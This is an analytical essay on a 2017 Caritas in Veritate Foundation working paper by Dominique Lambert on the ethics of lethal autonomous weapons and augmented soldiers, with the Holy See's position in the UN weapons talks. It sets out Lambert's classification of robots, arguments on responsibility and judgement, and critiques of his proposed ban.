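# The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's work on robots and autonomous weapons for the Holy See in Geneva

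## The foundation, the Holy See's Geneva mission and the UN talks

The Caritas in Veritate Foundation is a small Swiss foundation that supports the Holy See's diplomatic mission to the United Nations in Geneva by commissioning reports and organising events. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has its own diplomats and takes part in UN talks on subjects from migration to disarmament. In November 2017 the foundation published its ninth working paper, *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, in which the Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert examines the ethics of armed robots and of soldiers enhanced by drugs, implants or other technology. By then states had spent more than three years discussing in Geneva what to do about weapons that select their own targets, and the Holy See had called for a ban.

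### The Holy See and the talks on autonomous weapons

The Holy See is a permanent observer state at the UN, and its delegates may speak in the General Assembly but not vote. Its representative in Geneva is both apostolic nuncio (papal ambassador) and Permanent Observer, and leads the Permanent Observer Mission of the Holy See ("the mission"). Three holders of the post appear in this history. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi served from 2003 until early 2016, and Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič succeeded him. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has held the post since 2023, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

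The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The Holy See is a full party to the treaty, so its observer status at the UN matters less in these talks. The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions are in protocols that the parties can add as new weapons appear. Catholic Review mentions the protocols on land mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. The protocol on blinding lasers is the nearest model for a ban on autonomous weapons, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had put such lasers into general use. The parties work by consensus, so a single state can hold up a new protocol.

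Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is close to the United States Department of Defense's definition, which Lambert takes as a starting point. It excludes armed drones that a pilot steers remotely. States disagree on the exact boundary. A broad definition would include some air-defence systems already in service, and a ban based on a very narrow one might cover only machines that nobody has built.

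Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Tomasi discussed both rules in a May 2014 speech, which appears in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). He argued that people already find them extremely hard to apply in the heat of war, and that programmers cannot turn them into a technical matter.

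The parties to the CCW adopted their first mandate to discuss LAWS in 2013. Three informal meetings of experts followed, in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Because the meetings were informal, delegations could listen to specialists and exchange views but could not negotiate, a limit Tomasi noted at the start of the first meeting. In December 2016 the parties' review conference replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, a standing body with a formal mandate and a duty to report back. The group first met on LAWS in November 2017, the same month the foundation published Lambert's essays. The mission has continued to speak at the group's sessions. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports Balestrero's statement to the 2024 session.

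Alice de La Rochefoucauld, the foundation's director in 2017, writes that the mission had worked "from the beginning" with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the International Committee of the Red Cross and like-minded governments to secure a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning LAWS. The Campaign is a coalition of nongovernmental organisations. Shortly before the review conference of December 2021, Catholic Review reported that it had 180 member organisations from 68 countries. The Campaign hosts a copy of the foundation's working paper on its website.

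### The foundation and its ties to the mission

Tomasi set up the foundation together with the Geneva delegation of the Order of Malta, according to the delegation's account on the Order's website. The Order is a Catholic religious order that conducts its own diplomacy and also has observer status at the UN. The exact founding year is uncertain, but it was very likely in the early 2010s. The delegation's account appears to date from 2014, because it refers to an anniversary celebrated the year before, so the foundation existed by then. The editorial of the foundation's first working paper, *International Catholic Organizations and Catholic Inspired NGOs*, defends creating "another new foundation" and mentions the Arab Spring, which began at the end of 2010. The foundation shares its name, Latin for "charity in truth", with an encyclical that Pope Benedict XVI issued in 2009.

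That first editorial is worth a closer look, because it explains what the founders thought was missing in Geneva. More than 30 Catholic-inspired organisations were already at work at the UN there, besides the Holy See and the Order of Malta. What they lacked, on this view, was expert help with complicated procedures, and time to think beyond the next meeting. The foundation would supply the first through a network of professionals and the second by commissioning reports from research centres. The editorial also makes a bolder claim. Diplomatic language tends to screen out religious reasons as irrelevant, it argues, and Catholics should answer by offering more theology rather than less, with some prudence, since they might otherwise lose their credibility. The motto of the series, "The City of God in the Palace of Nations", has the same ambition. (The Palais des Nations is the UN's seat in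 Geneva.)

In that early text the foundation was to serve the Catholic organisations at their request. Its present description puts the mission at the centre. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation now lists four kinds of activity:

- It commissions reports. The board picks the subjects each year, with an eye to the UN's agenda and coming meetings, and the foundation distributes the results as working papers.
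- It plans and runs side events at the UN at the mission's request, and brings in outside experts to present or explain the Catholic position.
- It finds specialists who can deliver an expert report or analysis quickly on a subject under review at the UN.
- It builds up the mission itself, by coordinating an intern programme for young Catholics and by raising funds.

The foundation's legal ties to the mission are just as close. According to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Impressum*, it is registered in the canton of Fribourg, has its office in Chambésy, just outside Geneva, and is supervised by the Swiss federal authority for foundations. Whoever is nuncio serves as its legal representative and presides over its board. The current nuncio is Balestrero, and the other board members are two monsignors and three lay people. Mary Bernasconi handles the daily business under the board's direction.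 Donors fund the foundation, as its *Donate* page explains, and the contact address on a separate appeal, *Make a donation*, is an email account on the mission's domain.

The foundation does not claim to be independent of the mission, and a sceptical reader would not consider it so. Its primary aim, according to its *About* page, is to make the Church's positions "more understandable and visible" and so to increase their effect on international culture and law. It also promises donors academically rigorous research, and a report can be both rigorous and committed. But the ambassador who delivers the Holy See's statements on weapons also chairs the board that chooses what the foundation will study. That board seems unlikely to publish a defence of autonomous weapons. Agreement between the mission and a foundation report is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and the report's arguments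 have to be judged on their merits. The close relationship does help authors, because diplomats can quickly use their ideas in UN meetings.

### The working paper of 2017

The foundation's earlier subjects include patents on genetic resources, the financial crisis, the family and new forms of euthanasia, according to Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Publications*. The closest precedent for the paper on robots is Working Paper VI of 2015, *Nuclear Deterrence. An Ethical Perspective*, which covers the ethics of possessing nuclear weapons and the Church's position on deterrence. The Von Hügel Institute, a Catholic research institute in Cambridge, announced that paper and described the foundation as directly supporting the Holy See. The theologian Mathias Nebel had been a research associate at the institute before he left a post in Paris in 2014 to direct the foundation full time, according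 to Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Dr. Mathias Nebel*.

The Church had decades of papal and conciliar teaching on nuclear deterrence to interpret, but almost nothing specific on LAWS. De La Rochefoucauld concedes that Catholic social teaching had not previously addressed the issue, though she thinks its general principles answer most of the questions. Lambert therefore had to do more than restate settled doctrine for diplomats.

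By November 2017 Tomasi had been gone from Geneva for well over a year. Jurkovič was already speaking for the Holy See at the CCW meeting of April 2016, and if the present rule on the presidency applied then, he also chaired the foundation's board when the paper came out. He appears in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* only as the speaker of one of the statements it reprints. De La Rochefoucauld and Stefano Saldi, a member of the mission, edited the volume. Saldi also wrote the editorial with Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, also of the mission's staff. De La Rochefoucauld wrote the introduction to the mission's documents, where she gives "a firm 'no'" on the mission's behalf to the question of whether machines can take over human decisions about life and death.

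The book presents the views of both the foundation and the mission, and it can be hard to tell whose position a given sentence expresses. In their editorial, the mission's two officials write of "our overarching ethical criticism" of these weapons, meaning the loss of humanity and responsibility in the act of fighting. The summary on the foundation's page for *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* repeats the phrase almost word for word as the foundation's own.

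The first half of the volume consists of Lambert's three essays, each labelled "A Caritas in Veritate Foundation Report". The first and longest, at about thirty pages, defines robots and LAWS, sorts robots by the kind of control people keep over them, and sets out the dangers of arming them. The second, about half that length, discusses augmented soldiers, whose performance is raised by devices, drugs, implants or genetic change. The third, only a few pages long, proposes a general principle for judging military technology and a ten-point checklist. Clemencia Licona Manzur and Rhodri P. Thomas translated the second and third essays into English.

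Lambert teaches at the University of Namur, which Jesuits founded, and is a member of the Royal Academy of Belgium. He trained in physics and philosophy, and wrote a biography of Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and physicist who proposed an early form of the Big Bang theory. The notes to his essay on soldiers cite books by French-speaking philosophers on transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits by technical means), American and European reports on converging technologies, and a special issue on the augmented soldier that a French defence magazine produced with the research centre of the Saint-Cyr military schools. He is still a regular guest at Church events on the subject. In November 2024 he sat on a panel about AI and armed conflict at a conference for the 75th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, where Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, was among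 those who gave the opening greetings. The programme is in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *#TheSpiritofGeneva* (2024).

Despite the first editorial's talk of more theology, Lambert uses his closing essay to seek common ground with readers who do not share his faith. He opens with a line from Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'* about technology advancing faster than responsibility. But he then grants that it is hard to agree on one ethical framework in a multicultural setting, and offers his checklist as questions that states can consider whatever their philosophical or cultural differences. This is probably the more practical approach for a paper aimed at UN delegates.

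The second half reprints four of the mission's texts from the informal meetings:

- Tomasi's statement of 13 May 2014
- a longer paper on ethical questions, dated 16 April 2015
- a paper of 7 April 2016 that argues for prohibition
- Jurkovič's statement of 11 April 2016, which presented that paper to the meeting

A note to the second essay records that Lambert consulted a website on 16 June 2017, so he was still working on the essays more than a year after the last of these texts. The mission had therefore stated its positions before he finished, though readers who come to its documents after the essays may take them for an application of Lambert's ideas.

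### Side events

A side event is a talk or panel that a delegation holds alongside official UN business, usually to draw attention to a subject, and is not part of the negotiations. Since the foundation runs such events at the mission's request, one would expect a side event for a paper on LAWS, particularly in the month when the new expert group first met. There is no known public record of a launch for the working paper, or of any side event by the foundation on autonomous weapons. One may still have taken place, as small lunchtime panels are often poorly documented.

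The launch of a later book, *Outer Space and Humanity at a Crossroads*, gives a fair idea of the format. The mission presented the book with the foundation at the Palais des Nations to more than 125 people, by the foundation's count, including many ambassadors and senior diplomats. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the International Telecommunication Union, gave the keynote, and Balestrero moderated. Lambert explained the ethical principles the book proposes for regulating human activity in space. The other panelists were a former NASA astronaut, a space security specialist from the UN's disarmament research institute, and speakers from the French space agency and the satellite industry. Cardinal Parolin wrote the book's preface.

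This event most likely took place on Friday 16 January 2026. The foundation dates it to "Friday 16 February", but 16 February 2026 was a Monday, so the month is probably a mistake. That date was a Friday in 2024, but the announcement calls Fabiola Gianotti the former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, a post she held until the end of 2025.

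## Four kinds of robot and which of them the working paper would ban

In the first essay of de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume, Lambert defines robots in general before turning to the armed ones he wants states to prohibit. He defines a robot as a system that links sensors, which gather information about the surroundings, processors, which organise it using artificial intelligence programs, and effectors, which act on the surroundings. He considers it essential that the system can work at least partly without a human agent. His definition includes physical robots, which move on land, in the air or under water, and "bots", which operate in computer networks. His civilian example of a bot is software that trades on financial markets by itself.

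He adds that a physical robot is generally assumed to be recoverable after it acts, so a cruise missile does not count as one. This assumption matters for drones that destroy themselves on impact.

### Automatic, autonomous and innovative machines

In Lambert's terms, an automatic system works without supervision, but its designers know exactly what it will do because each stimulus produces a programmed response. An autonomous system is always somewhat unpredictable. He compares the mildest kind to a coin toss, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known but the next result is not. The programmers of such a machine have fixed every behaviour open to it and know how likely each one is, but they do not know what it will do in a particular situation. They still supervise it indirectly, because it can do nothing outside those behaviours.

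Lambert calls machines "innovative" if they learn or program themselves without human supervision. A self-learning machine finds correlations in the data it collects, forms new categories and uses them in later actions. A self-programming machine changes its own code, for example with genetic algorithms, which alter a program repeatedly and keep the versions that best meet some criterion. Either kind may do something nobody foresaw, such as leaving the area where its commanders meant it to stay.

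This distinction is less clear for a weapon than for a coin. A fair coin has the same odds wherever it is tossed. A weapon that either fires or holds fire also has only two outcomes, but the odds that it fires at the wrong person depend on who is in the street that day. A list of possible behaviours is therefore of little use to people who do not know the place. The mission had made the environment part of its own test in 2016, but Lambert's categories mostly leave it out.

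### Who controls what

Lambert identifies four jobs that people can keep or hand over to the machine: programming it, piloting it, supervising the piloting when it pilots itself, and supervising its learning, if it learns. He combines these with three phrases common in debates about military robots. A human "in the loop" keeps full and permanent control. A human "on the loop" has partial, indirect or intermittent control, and one "out of the loop" has given up control completely, except perhaps over programming and learning. The table, adapted from his, shows whether a human does each job. "Either" means a human may or may not do it.

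| Job | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Human | Either | Either |
| Piloting | Human | No human | No human |
| Supervising the piloting | Human | Human | No human |
| Supervising the learning | Human | Either | Either |

The "either" entries are the useful part because the usual phrases describe only who is piloting and who is watching. Two weapons may each have an operator "on the loop" with a stop button, even though engineers wrote all of one weapon's program and the other weapon has been rewriting its own for a month.

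From these distinctions Lambert derives four kinds of robot:

- A controlled robot is one whose programming, piloting and learning are all in human hands.
- A supervised robot pilots itself, but a human can intervene.
- An autonomous robot pilots itself, and no human can intervene, even from outside.
- An innovative robot is one whose programming or learning no human supervises.

The innovative kind overlaps with the supervised and autonomous kinds. Lambert divides both of those into a weak and a strong form, according to whether people still control the programming and the learning:

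| | Humans control both programming and learning | Humans have lost control of programming or learning |
|---|---|---|
| A human can intervene | Strongly supervised | Weakly supervised, and so innovative |
| No human can intervene | Weakly autonomous | Strongly autonomous, and so innovative |

The labels are easy to misread because "strong" means more human control when it describes supervision and less when it describes autonomy. The right-hand column follows from the definitions. If a machine writes or learns part of its program unsupervised, nobody knows the whole program, so nobody can list everything the robot might do, and that makes it innovative. A weakly supervised robot is still innovative, because a stop button lets its operator interrupt it but not predict what it would do next.

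Control and knowledge are less closely linked than Lambert suggests, and who made a program is only a rough guide to how well anyone can predict it. Engineers could pair a learning program with a separate lock that keeps the gun from firing outside a fixed area, and they would then know at least one limit on its behaviour. People can also write a program by hand that is too complicated for anyone to understand fully.

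### The scope of the ban

Lambert would ban innovative armed robots, mainly because they are unpredictable. Such a weapon could depart from the objectives its commanders set. It might even start targeting civilians for military gain, in violation of the rule of distinction. He argues that no responsible state would accept such a weapon and that no military or political leader could reasonably take the risk. He would also bar innovative robots from using tasers or tear gas in military policing, because any system that can injure people raises the same problem. He would let civilian research on learning machines continue, and he denies that a military ban would hold it back.

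The scope of the proposed ban changes from one statement to another. In his conclusion, Lambert first asks states to consider prohibiting research and development on armed robots that no human pilots or supervises and whose programming or learning is also not under human control. Only strongly autonomous weapons fit that description. A page later, he calls for a prohibition "in all cases" on developing innovative armed robots as he has defined them, which adds the weakly supervised ones. Abi Ghanem and Saldi's editorial is narrower, describing machines that lack human supervision of programming, piloting and learning all at once. The broad version is probably the best reading, because there Lambert refers explicitly to his own definition.

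Lambert also argues that "meaningful human control", which delegates at the CCW had been discussing, requires at least strong supervision. But he warns that supervision can be ineffective, because a supervised robot acts first and its operator corrects it afterwards. If the robot fires two seconds after choosing a target and the operator needs ten seconds to understand what is on the screen, the operator can only observe the damage, and the robot is autonomous in practice. He expects this in "a number of critical but frequent situations". He asks for great caution with such weapons but not a ban, which is a mild conclusion given how common he thinks the problem is.

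### The mission's tests of 2015 and 2016

The mission's own papers in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume use a different criterion for a ban. In April 2015 the mission proposed prohibiting any weapon that can kill and can escape effective human control. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that innovates by adopting behaviour its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed, which is close to Lambert's innovative robot. But it wrote that it was not seeking to ban autonomy as such. Even an automatic weapon could be prohibited if people might lose control of it.

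It is hard to say how much risk of losing control is too much. The mission argued that the logical limits of algorithms rule out any absolute guarantee that a robot will never do what its user has forbidden. It probably had in mind results such as Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs. If the mission required an absolute guarantee, its test would prohibit many ordinary guided weapons, since their software and electronics can fail too.

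The paper of April 2016 has a more detailed test, based on three questions:

1. How much do humans supervise the robot, and for how long?
2. Do they know all its possible behaviours?
3. Do they know the environment, meaning its boundaries, the people and objects inside it and the events likely to happen there?

On this account, human control is "significant" if an operator can switch off the autonomous mode at any time, the environment is closed and familiar, and all the robot's behaviours are known. The mission argues that a closed environment is not enough by itself, and gives the example of an unarmed robot that repairs equipment in a nuclear power plant. The plant's perimeter is well marked, but a robot that can reprogram itself would still be dangerous there.

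The mission writes that an armed robot is likely to raise serious legal and ethical problems if it lacks supervision or operates in an open environment. This 2016 test applies whether or not the robot learns, and few battlefields are closed and fully known, so it is stricter than Lambert's ban. It is also easier to apply, because a commander can check the limits of an area more easily than the full range of a program's behaviour.

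### Sorting particular weapons

A remotely piloted drone is a controlled robot, because a pilot steers it and decides when to fire. Lambert puts most of the aerial drones in use in 2017 in this class, and his ban would not cover them. If a drone's makers let it finish an attack by itself once jamming cuts the radio link, it becomes autonomous for the last stretch of the flight. Its software then determines whether it is innovative.

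A system that learns before delivery but not afterwards is harder to place. Engineers choose a set of images, train a neural network to recognise targets, and freeze it. Because they controlled the learning, the weapon is not innovative by Lambert's definition. It is strongly supervised if an operator can intervene, and weakly autonomous otherwise. But his reason for the ban may still apply, because nobody can predict how the network will respond to every possible scene. It could classify a muddy tractor as a tank, for example. Lambert says that a human tutor may direct the learning "totally or partially", but he does not specify how much direction is enough. The most serious gap in the classification is that the definition depends on who ran the training, while the argument for the ban depends on what people can foresee.

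A weapon that keeps learning in the field is innovative if nobody controls what it learns, and the broad version of the ban applies to it even when an operator is watching. If the weapon only collects data, and engineers retrain and test the network at base before installing a new version, humans still control the learning and the weapon is in the same category as the frozen system.

An unmanned vehicle could patrol a border strip under a fixed, hand-written program and fire on anyone who enters, with no operator able to stop it. Such a vehicle is weakly autonomous, so the ban on innovative robots would not cover it. But it does not meet Lambert's minimum of strong supervision, and it fails the mission's 2016 test for the same reason. Whether it passes the 2015 test depends on how likely it is to escape effective control. Lambert writes that law and ethics have to take account of weakly autonomous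 robots, but he gives no separate rule for them.

One-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode on it, may not be robots in Lambert's sense. He excludes cruise missiles, and a drone that destroys itself seems no more recoverable than a missile. Taken literally, this would exclude such drones from his classification, even one that learned in flight. But he requires only that robots be "potentially recoverable", and some of these drones can return if they find no target. It would be strange for the ban to depend on this, because an unpredictable weapon endangers civilians whether or not it comes back. The mission's 2016 definition makes no exception for unrecoverable weapons. It includes any weapon that can identify and select a target and trigger action against it without human supervision.

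### The objection that the ban is too narrow

The main objection to a ban centred on innovative machines is that it leaves out most of the autonomous weapons armies now have. Countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). As far as is publicly known, few of these rewrite their own programs in the field. Lambert's argument strengthens the objection, because if no responsible leader would want an innovative weapon, states give up little by banning it. He partly recognises this, since he expects states to agree fairly easily on weapons that might turn against their owners, but to find it much harder to ban weapons presented as a defence against swarms.

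The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a much broader definition. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whether or not it can learn. Once someone activates it, it strikes when its sensors detect a match with a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The Red Cross asked states to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Lambert's ban corresponds roughly to the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

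China and France have proposed definitions narrower than Lambert's. In a 2018 paper, China listed five characteristics of LAWS: they are lethal, carry out the whole task without human control, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that a person can stop falls outside this definition, however freely it learns, but Lambert would call it weakly supervised and ban it. In a 2016 paper, France limited LAWS to systems with no link at all to the military chain of command and stated that none yet existed. A ban based on either definition would probably not have required any army to give up a weapon it had.

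The latest CCW text is closer to the Red Cross definition. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, described LAWS as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target. The group revised this paragraph before adopting it in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair explained shortly before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had decided against referring to its design purpose or primary function. A weapon that makes its own choice within a class of targets counts as a LAWS, while one that attacks a particular formation chosen by the attack's planners apparently does not.

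Nigeria's delegate praised this approach as "technologically neutral", according to another United Nations transcript. Lambert's ban is not technologically neutral, because it depends on how a machine gets its program. Under the CCW text, both the border vehicle and a one-way drone that chooses its own targets with a frozen network would count as LAWS. But the text describes these weapons without prohibiting them. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. States may accept a broad definition more readily when no ban is attached to it.

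Lambert best answers the objection in the last lines of his essay, where he writes that vital decisions "cannot be delegated to objects". He applies this to LAWS in general as well as to highly innovative robots. Choosing whom to kill is a vital decision whether the program is fixed or rewrites itself, so the principle excludes the border vehicle too. Together with the demand for at least strong supervision, it supports a much wider ban, covering every armed robot that attacks when no human can stop it.

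But this reply makes the classification less important. If the wrong is delegating the decision, a perfectly predictable weapon can be as objectionable as an innovative one. Lambert could answer with two levels of rules, an outright ban on innovative weapons and compulsory strong supervision for the others, but he does not set this out. Defenders of fixed-program weapons can also argue that nobody has delegated the decision, because the people who wrote the rules and chose the area made it in advance and the machine only carries it out. Lambert counts such limits as indirect human supervision, so he needs a moral argument for why they are not enough when the machine can kill.

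## The moral arguments about armed robots and augmented soldiers

Lambert's case against armed robots depends on his view of what a human being is. His main rule, the principle of anthropological consistency, is that people should use a technology only in ways that remain compatible in the long term with what a human person is, including the body and its limits. The wording resembles a rule of the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Lambert quotes on responsibility, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

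Lambert explains the principle in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume as a way to avoid contradiction, since it makes no sense to build a technology to serve people if it diminishes them in body, mind or relationships. Read literally, this would also prohibit rifles, because every weapon is designed to injure people. Lambert therefore needs a fuller account of the person, and he describes people as beings who reveal themselves in deliberate acts, answer for those acts, live in relationship with others, and can feel compassion and forgive.

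### Responsibility

The argument that carries most weight for Lambert has four premises:

1. Only a free and conscious being can answer for an act.
2. A machine is neither free nor conscious, however well it performs.
3. Someone must answer for every decision to kill.
4. Autonomous weapons make it easier for the people who took that decision to disown it.

He concludes that people must keep control of armed robots, including their programming and learning. He relies on Kant for the link between freedom and responsibility. Kant defined a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, and a thing as something to which nothing can be imputed. Many defenders of autonomous weapons would accept this. They are more likely to dispute the claim that such weapons help people escape blame.

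Lambert grants that a commander who acts through a machine is, in principle, as responsible as one who acts directly. The mission's 2015 paper cites an old legal maxim to the same effect. But Lambert worries that this responsibility may be hard to establish in practice. If a robot shells a clinic, its commander can blame a software fault, and lawyers can call for expert reports until the trial stalls. Networks of machines make it even harder to find out who did what.

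If the problem is practical, better records and stricter rules might solve it. Lambert himself asks for "proper traceability" in the use of combat robots. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) recommends a log like an aircraft's flight recorder, with digital signatures that expose tampering. It also recommends that each robot have a registered legal custodian who would answer for its offences. States could add strict liability, which would make a weapon's owner pay for unlawful harm whether or not anyone was at fault, even if the weapon malfunctioned.

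These measures would probably meet much of Lambert's objection, but strict liability is better suited to compensation than to establishing criminal guilt. To convict someone of a war crime, a court normally has to establish what that person intended or knew. A log can prove that an officer switched the weapon on, but not that the officer meant it to kill the people it killed. It would be unfair to punish officers for something they could not have foreseen, but if nobody faces punishment, a rich state can treat compensation as a running cost.

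This remaining difficulty is greatest for innovative robots, because nobody knows everything they might do, and much smaller for a fixed program that engineers have tested thoroughly. The argument from responsibility therefore supports Lambert's ban on innovative weapons better than it supports a ban on all autonomous ones.

Later Church documents keep the emphasis on human responsibility. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, asks for accountability at each stage of any decision made with AI. The departments evidently did not think accountability was enough when machines can kill, because the note also repeats Pope Francis's call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 requires "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict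 Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

### Legal personality for robots

In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended studying a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Lambert considers this status extremely dangerous, whether the robots are civilian or military. In his view it would hide the people who made the decisions behind a legal fiction, even if a compensation fund paid the victims.

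*Robotisation of Life* (2019), a paper from the commission of EU bishops' conferences that cites the foundation's volume, responds to the objection that companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they have a conscience. It argues that human beings always act behind the fiction of a company. The bishops add that the law already has workable remedies, including rules on defective products and on damage done by things in a person's care.

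There are human beings behind a robot too, so the difference from a company is smaller than the bishops suggest. Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they also cite, gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, but it does not forbid the law to recognise other entities. Lambert could make better use of the comparison with companies. Incorporation often protects owners from a company's debts, and a robot with its own legal personality and a modest fund could protect an army in the same way.

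### Judgement and the case for robot soldiers

Lambert also argues that machines cannot apply the law of war properly:

1. Applying a law to a particular case takes interpretation, both of the rule and of the situation.
2. Sometimes people have to break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.
3. Machines only follow rules, including any rules they have for making new ones.
4. Machines therefore cannot take over legal and moral decisions about killing.

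The human ability involved is traditionally called prudence. Aristotle distinguished it from mathematical reasoning, and the mission's 2015 paper also draws on Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian. People acquire prudence through experience, by comparing the situations they have faced. Lambert gives the example of a fighter who is surrendering but still has a gun in his hand. A rule to shoot armed enemies would get him killed, but a soldier might see from how he holds the gun that he has given up.

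The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the opposing case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He proposes software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block the unlawful ones. He argues that a robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge and has no need to protect itself. It can therefore wait to find out whether an armed man is surrendering, while a frightened young soldier may shoot. Arkin claims only that robots could behave better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect.

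Lambert concedes that a well-programmed machine might sometimes avoid atrocities that soldiers commit, but says it could also malfunction or give too much weight to military advantage. His main complaint is that Arkin's proposal shows a loss of confidence in human beings. He argues that moral training can prevent torture and rape even under extreme pressure, and that a well-trained soldier can act as a "fuse" that interrupts the violence.

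This reply does not really answer Arkin. Armies have trained soldiers in the laws of war for generations, and some soldiers still murder civilians. If robots killed fewer civilians, the families of those spared would have little reason to mind what using robots implied about confidence in humanity. Whether robots would kill fewer is a factual question, and Lambert offers no evidence on it.

Lambert is also too quick to say that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, is the only ethic programmers can implement. Arkin's software would mostly enforce prohibitions, and "never fire on a marked ambulance" is easier to program than a calculation of everyone's well-being, although recognising the ambulance is difficult. Lambert could accept some of Arkin's idea by letting the software veto a soldier's shot but never start an attack. He already allows machines to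 advise people, and he discusses smart glasses that could warn a soldier against forbidden behaviour.

Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of fourteen scholars, offer a stricter version of the argument from prudence. They filed a brief in a United States appeals court supporting the AI company Anthropic in a dispute with the US Department of War, after the company had refused to allow its models to be used in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. They argue that for a violent act to be just, a human being must judge that the force is proportionate and spares noncombatants. Charles Camosy, one of the fourteen, said in Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) that "war is a human activity." On this view, autonomous weapons can never meet the conditions of a just war, however accurate they become.

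The scholars contrast their objection with Anthropic's, which is that present systems are not reliable enough. Better systems would answer Anthropic's objection but not theirs. A drawback of their position is that it makes Arkin's evidence irrelevant by definition. It also leaves open how specific the human judgement has to be. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates judges the attack before the shells land, and a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon for an hour could claim to do the same over a longer period.

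The scholars treat the conditions of just war as authoritative and the danger that responsibility will be obscured as a supporting reason, while Lambert bases his case mainly on responsibility.

### The limits of algorithms

Lambert cites Englert and his co-authors to show that a machine may be unable to calculate the right action even in ideal conditions. They describe a railway engineer with a criminal past who installs software to control a switch. A robot guard must decide whether to release her. If some input would make the software send a train into a group of workers, she must stay in custody; otherwise, she must go free. The guard has the complete program and as much time as it needs, and there is always exactly one right answer.

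Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get every such case right. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer for all programs. For any program *B* and input *y*, the engineer can write switch software that takes an input *n* digits long, runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps, and sends the train at the workers only if *B* has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous on some input exactly when *B* eventually stops. A guard that could judge every program correctly could therefore also solve the halting problem.

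The proof is sound, but it does not fully support Lambert's argument. It concerns the worst case, and the paper accepts that such cases may be rare and artificial. The paper also explicitly makes no claim about whether a human guard would do better. A person reading the same code might be just as stuck, so the theorem cannot show that human judgement is superior. Nor does it rule out cautious machines. The paper recommends that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification, and regulators could reject any weapon without one.

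Their paper is more useful to Lambert's argument about responsibility. They warn that a government could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime by calling the robot's error provably unavoidable, which is the kind of evasion Lambert fears.

### Whether machines can invent

Lambert claims that machines only follow rules, and he distinguishes innovation from creativity. He says a machine can produce new information, but only under rules that someone has given it, whereas a person can step back and change the whole framework. He takes this from Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican priest who wrote in 1950 that a machine "does not attain true invention".

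AI's results in mathematics make that hard to maintain in any ordinary sense of "invention". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The model found a disproof that generations of specialists had missed, and its makers could not have written it in.

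Lambert would probably answer as he does about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He says that a machine that passed every such test would still only have imitated a human being. He could add that a proof follows fixed rules and that others can check it line by line. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether an attack was proportionate, so success in mathematics is limited evidence of good judgement in war.

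His point about proportionality is good, but his appeal to imitation has a problem. If no performance could ever count as real invention, we cannot use the claim that machines do not invent to predict how they will perform, so it cannot support the prediction that a robot will misjudge the surrendering fighter. The claim can support the view that a robot is not a moral agent, but that is part of the argument about responsibility.

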